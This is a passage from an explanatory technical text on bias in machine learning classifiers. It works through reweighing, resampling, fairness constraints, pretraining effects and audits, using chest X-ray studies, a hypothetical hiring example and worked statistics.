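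The table gives the true and false positive rates that Glocker and colleagues found in MIMIC-CXR, using one cut-off for all patients. "No finding" means that the X-ray shows no disease, so a false positive for this label is a missed illness. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Label and test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, original | 75% / 19% | 74% / 17% | 80% / 25% |
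| No finding, resampled | 74% / 20% | 73% / 19% | 77% / 21% |
| Pleural effusion, original | 84% / 22% | 84% / 20% | 79% / 15% |
| Pleural effusion, resampled | 85% / 22% | 82% / 22% | 80% / 16% |

Resampling removed most of the gap in false positive rates for "no finding" but little of the gap for pleural effusion. Changing the disease rate alone shouldn't alter a fixed classifier's error rates, as Asiaee and Aryan proved, so the improvement for "no finding" probably came from matching ages or from changing the mix of illnesses among ill patients.

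For pleural effusion, the network's true and false positive rates were lower for Black patients than for white patients, as one would expect if it had learned an offset that was too low for Black patients. In the training data, 16% of Black patients' images and 27% of white patients' images had this label. But the same pattern could arise if, for example, Black patients with an effusion tended to have milder ones.

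Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection and found similar gaps. They suggest that the make-up of the test sets may be responsible, not bias in the networks. This explanation is less convincing for pleural effusion. The label was less common among Black patients in both training sets, so both networks could have learned an offset in the same direction.

They also warn against assuming that a network uses everything its features contain. Researchers often freeze a network trained to predict disease and train a new last layer to predict race. If the new layer fails, the disease classifier can't have been using race, but success doesn't show that it was, because the new layer may combine the features differently from the layer that predicts disease. A better test is to remove a direction in the features that encodes race and check whether the disease predictions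 change.

### Ranking and cut-offs in 2026

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of building a disease classifier on top of one foundation model. The test set was resampled to make the demographic groups equal in size while preserving disease rates. Features from the early layers revealed race least but produced the largest differences between groups.

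This supports the warning about features, but the team measured only AUC, so the study would not detect a classifier that used race to lower every score in one group.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on features from nine public networks and gave each classifier a single cut-off for all patients. None of the classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC, a measure of ranking, within either of two hospitals. But in one hospital, 107 had a significant racial difference in false positive rates, and the group with the highest rate had a median of 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy images than the group with the lowest. In the other hospital, 54 had a significant difference, and the median gap across all the classifiers was 6 per 100.

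The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed cases, which again resembles an offset. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the typical classifier raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of white patients'. It found 50% of the Hispanic patients' cases and 70% of the white patients'.

Lotfinia and colleagues then trained some of the underlying networks on equal numbers of images from each racial group. The median gap in false positive rates was 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 without balancing. This is consistent with the last layer causing the gap, because they still trained that layer on unbalanced data. However, they did not equalise disease rates or severity, and they don't claim to have identified the cause. They also can't rule out differences in AUC, because some groups were small.

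Combining patients from different hospitals can also create a misleading gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the patients, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC. The racial mix differed between hospitals, so the comparison was partly between hospitals.

### Are backgrounds a fair stand-in for race and sex?

Backgrounds and colours are realistic substitutes for race and sex in one important way, because networks can easily recognise all four. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues found that classifiers could identify sex from X-ray features almost perfectly and race nearly as well. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped women's positive labels, networks learned strong sex-linked patterns from X-rays.

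The usual benchmarks are much more skewed than the medical data, though. The difference in pleural effusion rates between Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR corresponds to an offset of about 0.66, while the offset in Waterbirds is 5.89. A network that fails badly on waterbirds in a forest might be affected only slightly by the difference in pleural effusion rates. But disease can be harder to recognise than a bird, and even a small offset matters more when the evidence in the image is weak.

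Pasting a duck onto a forest background leaves the duck unchanged, so any difference in the network's answer comes from the background. But patients of different races or sexes may also differ in anatomy, age, severity of illness or how the X-ray was taken. Equal disease rates don't remove these differences, so a gap on a balanced medical test needs more investigation than the same gap on Waterbirds.

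CelebA is a partial compromise, since it uses real people and a social group. A single gender direction is difficult to find there, which suggests that methods developed on image backgrounds may work less well on people. But hair colour is a much simpler label than disease because it is visible in the photograph. A program extracted the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports, and resampling the test set does not correct any mistakes it made.

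## Whether correcting the training data removes the disparity

If skewed records make a classifier treat groups differently, correcting the records should stop it. The employer can give some records more weight than others, change which records go into the training set, or leave the records alone and adjust the scores afterwards. Any of these can close the gap in the hiring example, but some produce better decisions than others, and some do harm if the groups really differ.

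### Weights, samples and scores

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised the best-known method, called reweighing. Every record gets a weight, which sets how much an error on that record counts during training. For a record with group g and label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The top line is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the share that actually do. With equal-sized groups, the employer's file gives these weights:

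| | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified A | 25% | 17.5% | 0.70 |
| Unqualified A | 25% | 32.5% | 1.30 |
| Qualified B | 10% | 17.5% | 1.75 |
| Unqualified B | 40% | 32.5% | 0.81 |

The method needs only one weight for each combination of group and label, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes. Adding a second two-valued attribute, such as age over or under 40, would raise the number of weights from four to eight.

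After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 35%, so knowing someone's group no longer helps the model predict the label. Neither does a proxy that is related to the label only through the group. In the work-test example, the cut-off is then 0.31 for everyone, the same as when the employer deletes the group column and there are no proxies.

Resampling has the same aim. If the file has 1,000 people from each group, the employer can draw 350 qualified and 650 unqualified records from each, using some of the 200 qualified Bs more than once. Or the employer can keep 200 people from each of the four combinations and discard the other 1,200. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) treat these as versions of one method, but they lead to different cut-offs here because each group's base rate is 35% in the first file and 50% in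 the second. The second rate happens to be right for the new applicants.

If the employer knows that three-quarters of the qualified Bs are missing and that the labels are correct, a more exact remedy is to count each remaining qualified B four times. Blum and Stangl use this weight, the inverse of the share of qualified Bs who stayed in the records.

| Correction | Base rates after correction, A / B | True positive rate on the balanced test, A / B |
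|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 20% | 84% / 62% |
| Reweighing | 35% / 35% | 76% / 76% |
| 200 records of each kind | 50% / 50% | 84% / 84% |
| Qualified Bs count four times | 50% / 50% | 84% / 84% |

Reweighing closes the gap partly by rejecting more of the qualified applicants in group A. It makes group and label independent in the training data but keeps the overall share of qualified people at 35%, which is lower than the share among the new applicants.

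A weight of four also gives the right decisions if the manager mislabelled 60% of the qualified Bs, provided the model is flexible enough to fit the weighted records. But the scores are still wrong. Weighting raises the highest score a B can get from 40% to only 73%. The errors happen to cancel out at a cut-off of 50%, because half of the Bs really are qualified, but at a cut-off of 80% the employer would still reject every B.

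The employer can also keep the original model and shift each group's log-odds:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + logit(base rate among applicants) − logit(base rate in the records)

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for a group whose base rate changes while its qualified and unqualified members keep the same features. For Bs in the second city, where half are qualified, the correction is +1.39. It raises the estimated chance that a B with a test result of 0.5 is qualified from 40% to 73%, the same as for an A. If 35% of Bs were qualified, the correction would be +0.77. In the first city, where the recorded 20% is accurate, it is zero. The employer therefore has to estimate the real base rate from something other than the old records.

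This correction also requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Employers often don't have that information, and applicants may refuse to give it. Using it may also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex, and adding 1.39 to one group's log-odds looks very much like such an adjustment. Reweighing needs group membership only during training, so the employer still has to collect it for the old records but not for new applicants.

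### When the groups really differ

Reweighing treats every difference in recorded base rates as an error. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested what happens when the difference is real. They ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people each, with accurate labels. In the most harmful setting, a minority making up 20% of the population had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else.

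Reweighing made the two groups' false negative rates more equal, but it raised the minority's rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from this increase rather than from finding more cases in the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the harm. The pattern held for six types of classifier.

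Most of the harm from reweighing fell on the minority because of how the weights are calculated. They move both groups to the overall disease rate, which is 10.7% here and is mostly determined by the majority. This lowers the minority's log-odds of disease by about 0.26 and raises the majority's by only 0.08.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that whether to reweigh the data depends on why the rates differ. If a minority group has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing will cause the classifier to miss more cases. If doctors screen the group's members less often, the group will seem to have fewer cases than it does, and reweighing may partly correct this. The reweighing formula uses only the recorded rates, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

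### Changing the racial mix

A more common suggestion is to add people from the disadvantaged group to the training data. Jeong, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, using data from more than 20,000 American high school students. They trained random forests to predict whether a student would score in the top half on a ninth-grade mathematics test, based on earlier grades and surveys of students and parents. Race was not a feature.

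| | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic and Native American students |
|---|---|---|
| Actually in the top half | 57% | 38% |
| Predicted to be in the top half | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 21% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 18% |

The accuracy is identical, but the errors go in different directions. If a school used the predictions to assign students to advanced classes, it would wrongly keep out 37% of the capable students in the second group and 21% of those in the first. Some difference in error rates is expected because the test is not balanced. But the forest also amplified the gap between the groups, from 19 points in the actual results to 23 in its predictions.

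Jeong and colleagues then varied the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the training set from 0% to 100%, keeping its size at 4,120. As the share rose, false negative rates rose and false positive rates fell in both groups. Across the experiment, false negative rates ranged from about 20% to 50% and false positive rates from about 10% to 40%. The gaps between the groups remained at every mix and were slightly smaller near 0%, when the training set was almost entirely white and Asian.

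To see why, the researchers plotted each forest's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. The eleven curves almost coincided, so the forests were about equally good at separating strong students from weak ones. The mix of students in the training data mainly affected how often the forests predicted success. Adding students from the group with the lower base rate moved the overall base rate from 57% towards 38%, which made the forest less likely to predict success for any student.

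The hiring example works the same way if the employer deletes the group column and there are no proxies. The classifier picks 84% of the qualified people in both groups if it is trained only on As, which gives a cut-off of 0, and 62% in both if it is trained only on Bs, which gives a cut-off of 0.69. If the employer keeps the group column, the mix matters even less, because 20% of Bs have a positive label whether they make up 10% or 90% of the file, and a model that fits the records learns the same offset of 1.39. Removing the offset requires changing the share of positive labels within a group, as reweighing does.

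At 0%, the forest was trained only on white and Asian students, so it can't have learned from its data that the other students do worse, yet the gap was nearly as large. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, probably differences in the features. Family income, for example, may help predict mathematics results among white and Asian students and also be lower on average in the other group. When the researchers removed the five features that best predicted race, including family income and a parent's education, the gap in false negative rates fell from 16 points to 11 and the gap in false positive rates fell from 13 points to 7. Accuracy hardly changed.

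Jeong and colleagues still recommend adjusting the racial mix of the training data to narrow the gaps. Their curves are a good argument against this, since a school could get almost the same effect by moving the cut-off, without discarding any data.

### Balanced photographs that still reveal gender

Balancing labels within groups is a better test of the claim that the training distribution determines the disparity. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) did this with two collections of photographs, COCO for objects and imSitu for activities. The researchers removed photographs until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained networks to predict the objects or activities, but not gender.

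The researchers measured bias by how accurately a second network could predict the gender of the person in a photograph, first from the correct labels and then from the trained model's outputs. Random errors make labels less revealing of gender, so the researchers added such errors to the correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. Amplification is the second network's accuracy on the model's outputs minus its accuracy on these degraded labels.

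| Gender guessed from | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 68% | 53% | 68% | 54% |
| Labels with random errors | 61% | 53% | 56% | 53% |
| Model's outputs | 70% | 63% | 77% | 75% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but amplification did not decrease. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled features of the photographs, which cannot be balanced without labels. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and are more often photographed with women. A network that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking more often for women.

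Another of their results supports this explanation. When they covered everyone in the COCO photographs with black boxes, the second network could still predict gender from the model's outputs 64% of the time, so the surroundings must contain information about gender.

However, "no smaller" applies only to amplification. In COCO, balancing made the model's outputs 7 points less revealing of gender, but the amplification figure doesn't show this improvement because the labels became less revealing too. The comparison is also uneven because the second network saw the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels, and scores can reveal more even if the model's final answers don't. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from about 22,800 images to 6,200, which made the model noticeably less accurate. The study is good evidence that balanced labels don't make a network ignore gender, but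 it doesn't measure how much more often the network makes mistakes about women than about men.

Adversarial training was more successful. It trains a network to perform its task while preventing a second network from predicting gender from the first network's features. This cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, with little loss of accuracy. Combining it with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but accuracy was lower.

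### When balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing group and label is enough under two conditions. First, the legitimate features must depend on the label but not on the group once the label is known. Second, the other features must provide no further information about the label or the legitimate features once the group is known. The work test meets the first condition, and a neighbourhood that only indicates someone's group meets the second.

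They tested this with handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as small or large. The top of each image had a strip of red or blue noise, which served as the group. These are the results on test images in which colour had no link to the label:

| Training set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to label | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, but with a second marker linked to the label | 65% | 56% |
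| Balanced, but colour depends on both group and label | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked very well in the simple case, and a new classifier could no longer predict the colour from the network's features. The second marker, a green cross, caused a failure like the one with children and cooking. An employer would have the same problem if most of the qualified people in its records came from one office, which also employed mostly As. Balancing group and label would leave the link between office and label, and the classifier would keep favouring people from that office.

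The 0% comes from a feature that depends on both group and label. Suppose every A in the records took a certain course, but only the qualified Bs did. Even in a balanced file, nobody without the course is qualified, so the classifier learns to reject anyone who hasn't taken it. If none of the Bs among the new applicants have taken it, the classifier rejects them all. In this case, penalizing predictions that differed by group among people with the same label markedly improved the worst-group accuracy, but the same penalty made things worse with the second marker.

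Balancing can also damage useful information. Schrouff and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful, with altered spellings such as "thexxxx" marking the groups. Unlike in the digit task, where the label determines the shape, the text here influences the label, so choosing reviews by label also changes which texts appear in each group. The balanced model treated the groups far more equally than one trained on data balanced only by label, but its accuracy on data like its own training set was 57%, compared with 66% for the other model.

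On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, balancing gender and hair colour in the training data raised worst-group accuracy on a balanced test from 31% to 67%, still 17 points below the average of 84%. The researchers suspect that other attributes linked to hair colour cause the remaining gap, but they couldn't identify any single one.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased records

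The employer could also leave the records as they are and constrain the algorithm. Blum and Stangl studied a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. They proved that the most accurate classifier that meets this constraint on the biased records can also be the most accurate one for the real population, so the constraint can improve accuracy.

The constraint has this effect for two reasons. First, if the records lose or mislabel qualified Bs at random, those still labelled "qualified" are a random sample of all qualified Bs, so the classifier's true positive rate for Bs is the same in the biased records as in reality. Second, a classifier that rejected all Bs would have to reject all As too, which would cause many errors among the As, whose labels are correct.

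If r is group B's share of the population, η the probability that someone's features point the wrong way, and β the share of qualified Bs who stay in the records, recovery from missing people requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

In the employer's case, where β is 0.25, the constraint raises the limit on η from 20% to 38% if the groups are equally large before anyone goes missing. The constraint makes a larger difference when labels are wrong. If the manager has mislabelled 60% of qualified Bs, an unconstrained algorithm rejects all Bs even when the features are perfect, but a constrained one finds the best classifier if η is below about 29%.

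Other constraints are less robust. Requiring equal selection rates fails even with perfect features, because a perfect classifier picks 50% of the As in the records but only 20% of the Bs. Requiring both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates works when people are missing from the data, but not when labels are wrong. Each mislabelled B that the best classifier picks is a false positive according to the records, so that classifier violates the constraint.

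Reweighing can recover the best classifier when the data has only missing records or only wrong labels, but not always when it has both. Blum and Stangl's example can be illustrated with 800 members of group B, 200 of them qualified. Two-thirds of the unqualified Bs are missing from the records, and a manager mislabels half of the qualified ones. That leaves 400 Bs, 100 of them labelled "qualified". The share labelled qualified is still 25%, so reweighing changes nothing. But half of the Bs who look qualified have a negative label, and with slightly more mislabelling the algorithm would reject them all. The equal opportunity constraint still works in this case if group A is large enough.

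The theorem assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that features are equally reliable for everyone. Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relaxed the second assumption by letting η vary between people, as long as it never exceeds a limit that satisfies the inequalities. The work test does not meet even this weaker condition, because people with results near 0 are about as likely to be qualified as not. With equal-sized groups in the file, the constraint would give both groups a true positive rate of 76% if people were missing and 71% if labels were wrong. This would close the gap, but the classifier would still be worse than one trained on undistorted records.

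*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on simulated data, using the version of the constraint that equalises both error rates. The minority was 20% of the population, η was 40%, and the model was a logistic regression with just seven parameters. The constrained model agreed with the best possible classifier an average of 84% of the time with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of the qualified minority members were missing.

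Unequal base rates caused a failure that more data could not fix. When the best classifier would pick 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of minority cases, even with 30,000 training examples. With those rates and an η of 40%, the best classifier has a true positive rate of 86% for the majority and 60% for the minority, and the constraint forbids that gap. Akpinar and colleagues found the same problem when labels were noisier in one group than in the other. An η of 40% is very high, so a model with more informative features might need less data, but the best classifier would still violate the constraint.

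### When a constraint helps after a shift

Subha Maity and colleagues asked a more general question in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They assumed that a model's error rate within each group stays the same after training, while the sizes of the groups change. Suppose an ordinary model gets 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority wrong, and a model constrained to equal error rates gets 18% of each wrong. The constrained model is more accurate overall only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the people it is used on:

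(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%

They also considered constraints that equalise errors among people with the same label. Enforcing such a constraint in training recovers the best classifier for the new population if that classifier satisfies the constraint and the overall share of positive labels is the same in the training and new populations. This holds however much the groups' shares within each label change.

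This explains why equalising true positive rates doesn't fully repair the hiring classifier. Overall, 35% of the people in the records are qualified, compared with 50% of the applicants. If the records had shown 80% of As and 20% of Bs as qualified, the difference between the groups would be larger, but the overall share would be the correct 50%. The constraint would then give both groups a cut-off of 0 and a true positive rate of 84%.

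Maity and colleagues tested models on COMPAS data with equal numbers of people from four groups defined by race and sex, keeping the overall reoffending rate the same. The constrained model was right 65.2% of the time and the ordinary one 63.4%. On test data with the original mix, the ordinary model did better, 66.8% to 66.0%. The results fit the theory, but the differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. A developer who tested only on the original mix would have concluded that the constraint reduces accuracy.

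### Which training data count when a model is pretrained

Many developers now start with a network that has been pretrained, meaning it has already learned general features from a huge collection of images or text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set for their own task. Correcting the fine-tuning set does not change the data used for pretraining.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that image models could keep biases from pretraining even after fine-tuning on explicitly debiased data. This happened both with biases the researchers had planted and with biases from standard datasets such as ImageNet. One likely reason is that corrected data can teach a network to ignore a cue only if the cue appears in the data. If no CV in the employer's corrected file mentions a women's sports team, training on that file won't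 teach the network to ignore such a mention.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that, in two classification tasks, reducing stereotypes in a pretrained language model did little to reduce disparities after fine-tuning. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained those disparities better. But pretraining still mattered, because changing only how often groups and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not work well on a pretrained model.

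The two results are compatible if pretraining mainly determines which features a network has and fine-tuning mainly determines how it uses them. A base-rate offset is part of how the network uses its features, so fine-tuning on the employer's old records would teach almost any capable network to score Bs lower, even if someone had carefully cleaned the pretraining text. If the records are corrected, fine-tuning no longer teaches that offset, but the network may still respond to cues that the records don't cover.

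In the 2026 X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, balancing only the pretraining images by race did not shrink the gap in false positive rates, which fits this account. Pretraining can also help. In the CelebA experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet before using the balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 67% to 73%, though results varied enough between runs that the true gain could be smaller.

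What happens with today's large language models is less clear, because the two 2022 studies used much smaller models and the X-ray results may not apply to text. An employer could test this for one task by fine-tuning several pretrained models on the same corrected records and comparing them on a balanced test. If the gaps between groups varied more across these models than across repeated runs of a single model, at least part of the disparity would come from the pretrained models.

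## What an audit of the data finds and what an audit of the model finds

An employer who suspects a problem can audit the records before training a classifier or audit the finished classifier, and each audit can miss faults that the other finds. A data audit is cheaper because it needs only the records, and it can stop the employer from building a bad model. A model audit measures how the classifier would treat applicants, but the auditor has to find out which people in the test are actually qualified.

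### Three measures of a data set

Ceccon and colleagues proposed a Data Bias Profile, a short numerical summary that developers could attach to a data set's documentation. Its first measure, the representation difference (RD), compares the sizes of the groups:

RD = share of people in group A − share in group B

The second, the separation difference (SD), is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains a classifier on part of the records and applies it to the rest. Let AUC(A, B) be the chance that it scores a random positive from A above a random negative from B, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

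SD = ½ × [AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B) + AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A)]

Rearranging the terms shows that SD is how much more often a positive from A outranks a negative than a positive from B does, averaged over negatives from the two groups. If a manager has marked many qualified people in B as unqualified, the classifier learns to score people in B low, so even those correctly labeled positive outrank fewer negatives.

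The third measure is the proxy score, which Ceccon and colleagues call sAUC.

The auditor can calculate all three measures without any clean data. To test them, Ceccon and colleagues distorted whole data sets, including the part they used for measurement. They removed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group, flipped up to 95% of its positive labels, or added a feature and increased its correlation with group membership. Each measure rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed fairly flat with the other two. The exception was COMPAS, where SD barely changed no matter how many labels they flipped.

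### One base rate, three explanations

The employer's records show 20% of Bs as qualified, compared with 50% of As. The table gives the profile for each of three possible reasons for this difference, using the work test with means of +1 and −1. Each case has 1,000 As. The classifier used for SD fits the records exactly and has the group column, while the proxy score uses only the work test.

| Why the records show 20% | RD | SD | Proxy score |
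|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the qualified Bs are missing | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| The manager mislabelled 60% of the qualified Bs | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Only 20% of Bs are qualified | 0 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

People missing from the data and a real difference between the groups give the same SD and the same proxy score. Only RD separates the two here, and it would also be 0.23 if fewer people from group B had worked for the employer. An auditor with only these records can't tell whether the 20% is wrong.

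Wrong labels are easier to detect. SD is nearly three times as high, and the Bs in the file did as well on the work test as the As, so test results don't indicate group. An auditor who found that Bs had equally good test results but far fewer "qualified" labels would have reason to suspect the manager. This wouldn't be proof, since the test might overstate how well Bs do the job.

SD depends on proxies, though. If the classifier can't tell the groups apart, random mislabelling leaves SD at zero, because the Bs who keep their positive labels have the same test results as qualified As. Weak proxies may be why SD barely changed on COMPAS, but they can't be the whole explanation, since SD rose on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

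Ceccon and colleagues also used the profile to predict whether removing the single feature most strongly correlated with the group would reduce disparities. SD and the proxy score were both high for married and unmarried people in Adult, and both low for white people and others in Folktables. As predicted, removing the feature reduced disparities sharply in Adult and hardly changed them in Folktables.

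Ceccon and colleagues read the high SD in Adult as label bias, which is too strong a conclusion. The incomes in Adult could be correct, and the table shows that a real difference between groups also raises SD. They concede that it may be impossible to distinguish faulty data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no thresholds for an acceptable score, so the profile is more useful for comparing data sets than for passing or failing one.

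No profile of the records is enough to predict what a particular learning procedure will do. Classifiers trained on the same file can learn half of group B's offset, all of it, or more. If the employer starts from a pretrained model, the file also leaves out most of the data the model was trained on.

### Auditing data collected from the web

Auditing pretraining data is hard because the collections are huge and rarely record who is in them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) audited a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They used one program to find the people in the images and trained other programs to label each person's apparent gender and race, producing labels for about 200 million people.

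About 42% of these people looked male and 35% female, while the rest were unclear or appeared in mixed groups. In images with crime-related words in the caption, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the collection would suggest, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often.

Girrbach and colleagues then asked whether such patterns predict how models behave. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among captioned images that showed only women or only men. They also measured whether CLIP, a model trained on the collection to match images with text, matched the word more closely with photographs of women or of men. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, depending on which photographs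 they used.

They found much the same with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They generated up to 100 usable pictures for each word and counted the women. The captions predicted 63% to 64% of the variation, even though its developers had trained it on subsets of a larger, related collection.

This is strong evidence that pretraining data shape a model's associations, but the percentages measure how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, not how much of the bias the data caused. If a model doubled the lean of every word, a straight line would still fit perfectly, so the result can't rule out amplification. The researchers also didn't change the data and retrain the model, which would have meant training CLIP from scratch.

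The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. The race labels are also less certain. The program agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but neither rate was very high.

An employer who fine-tunes a model on its own records can't infer from any of this how the model will treat a B applicant. The data audit shows which associations to look for, and a balanced test shows whether they affect the model's decisions.

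### Building a balanced test

A balanced test of the hiring classifier takes four steps.

1. Sample people from the population that will apply, and keep them out of both the training data and the data used to choose the cut-off.
2. Find out who is really qualified, without relying on the old records.
3. Randomly choose equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people from each group.
4. Run the classifier with its final cut-off, and compare the groups' true positive rates, false positive rates and selection rates.

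The labels have to be corrected before the test is balanced. Suppose an auditor balances the mislabelled file by choosing 500 Bs marked "qualified" and 500 marked "unqualified". Three in eight of those marked "unqualified" are actually qualified, so 69% of the Bs in this test are qualified, not the intended 50%.

The auditor doesn't have to discard anyone in the third step. With a base rate of 50%, the selection rate is the average of the true and false positive rates, so the auditor can measure both rates on everyone and then calculate the selection rate a balanced test would give.

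The test also needs enough people. To compare true positive rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximate formula for the number of qualified people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Suppose the classifier has learned half of group B's offset and picks 84% of qualified As and 74% of qualified Bs. Then n is 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01, which rounds up to 257. With an equal number of unqualified people, the test needs 1,028 people in all.

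| True positive rates | Gap | Qualified people per group | People in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 62% | 22 points | 60 | 240 |
| 84% and 74% | 10 points | 257 | 1,028 |
| 84% and 79% | 5 points | 942 | 3,768 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A test with 60 qualified people per group would miss the 10-point gap almost three-quarters of the time, so "no significant difference" means little without a margin of error.

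If only 20% of available Bs are qualified, the auditor would have to assess about 1,300 of them to find 257 qualified ones. To test a smaller subgroup, such as women in group B, the auditor would need the same numbers from that subgroup.

Good labels are usually the most expensive part. Hiring a random sample of applicants would give the most convincing labels, but few employers could hire 1,000 people this way. A cheaper option is a short paid work trial, judged by assessors who don't know the classifier's scores or, where possible, the applicants' groups. A hospital could ask several radiologists to read each image instead of taking diagnoses from old reports.

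Each of these is still an indirect measure, so Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible target labels and compare them. If Bs do worse than As according to one assessor but not sales figures or customer ratings, the auditor should find out why before using any of these as a target label.

Researchers testing methods rather than a particular employer's classifier have other options. Legast and colleagues mention data sets with both fair and biased labels, artificial data, and census data from periods with different levels of bias. They consider the census data more likely to contain other unwanted biases.

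### When the test has the same faults as the training data

Many developers test only on a random part of the old records. Legast and colleagues tried eight corrections while comparing distorted and clean test data, and the wrong corrections often looked better on the distorted data.

With label bias in the online science course, three corrections looked good on the distorted test data. One changed training labels near the pass mark, another removed the group column, and the third randomly changed some decisions to equalise error rates. Clean labels showed that all three had lost a lot of accuracy. The two corrections that did best on clean labels looked poor on the distorted ones. Both changed the model's least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, one to equalise selection rates and the other to equalise true positive rates.

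In the hiring example, when 60% of the qualified Bs have the wrong label, a classifier that rejects every B agrees with the recorded labels for 80% of Bs, while one with the correct cut-off agrees for only 64%. A developer who chose by accuracy on the recorded labels would therefore pick the first classifier. On the true labels, it is correct for only 50% of Bs, while the second is correct for 84%.

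The usual fairness measures can also mislead. On the mislabelled records, the correct classifier seems to have a false positive rate of 41% for Bs and 16% for As, because many of the Bs counted as false positives are qualified.

Legast and colleagues concluded that selection bias damaged the evaluation of their models more than the training. In the work-test example with strong features (means of +2 and −2), a classifier trained on the file with missing Bs selects the two groups at rates only 2 points apart on a balanced test. On a test set with the same people missing, the gap is 30 points, because the classifier mostly identifies qualified people correctly and few of the Bs left in that test set are qualified.

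An auditor who tries to remove that gap can create a new one. With means of +1 and −1, the auditor would have to lower the cut-off for Bs to −0.71 to pick half of them in the skewed file. On the balanced test, the classifier would then pick 67% of Bs and 50% of As. Legast and colleagues saw the same thing after malicious selection. Two methods that equalised selection rates on the distorted data disadvantaged women, the group that the malicious selection had favoured.

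The direction of the error depends on who is missing from the test. After self-selection, the men left in the test deserved to pass more often, so the gap in selection rates made the models look fairer to men than they were.

The table summarises how the eight corrections performed on clean data. "Restores" means results came close to those of a model trained on undistorted data, and "harms" means the correction introduced substantial new unfairness.

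| Correction | Wrong labels | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Removing the group column | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Changing training labels to equalise base rates | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Changing uncertain decisions to equalise selection rates | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Changing uncertain decisions to equalise true positive rates | Mixed | Mixed | Harms |
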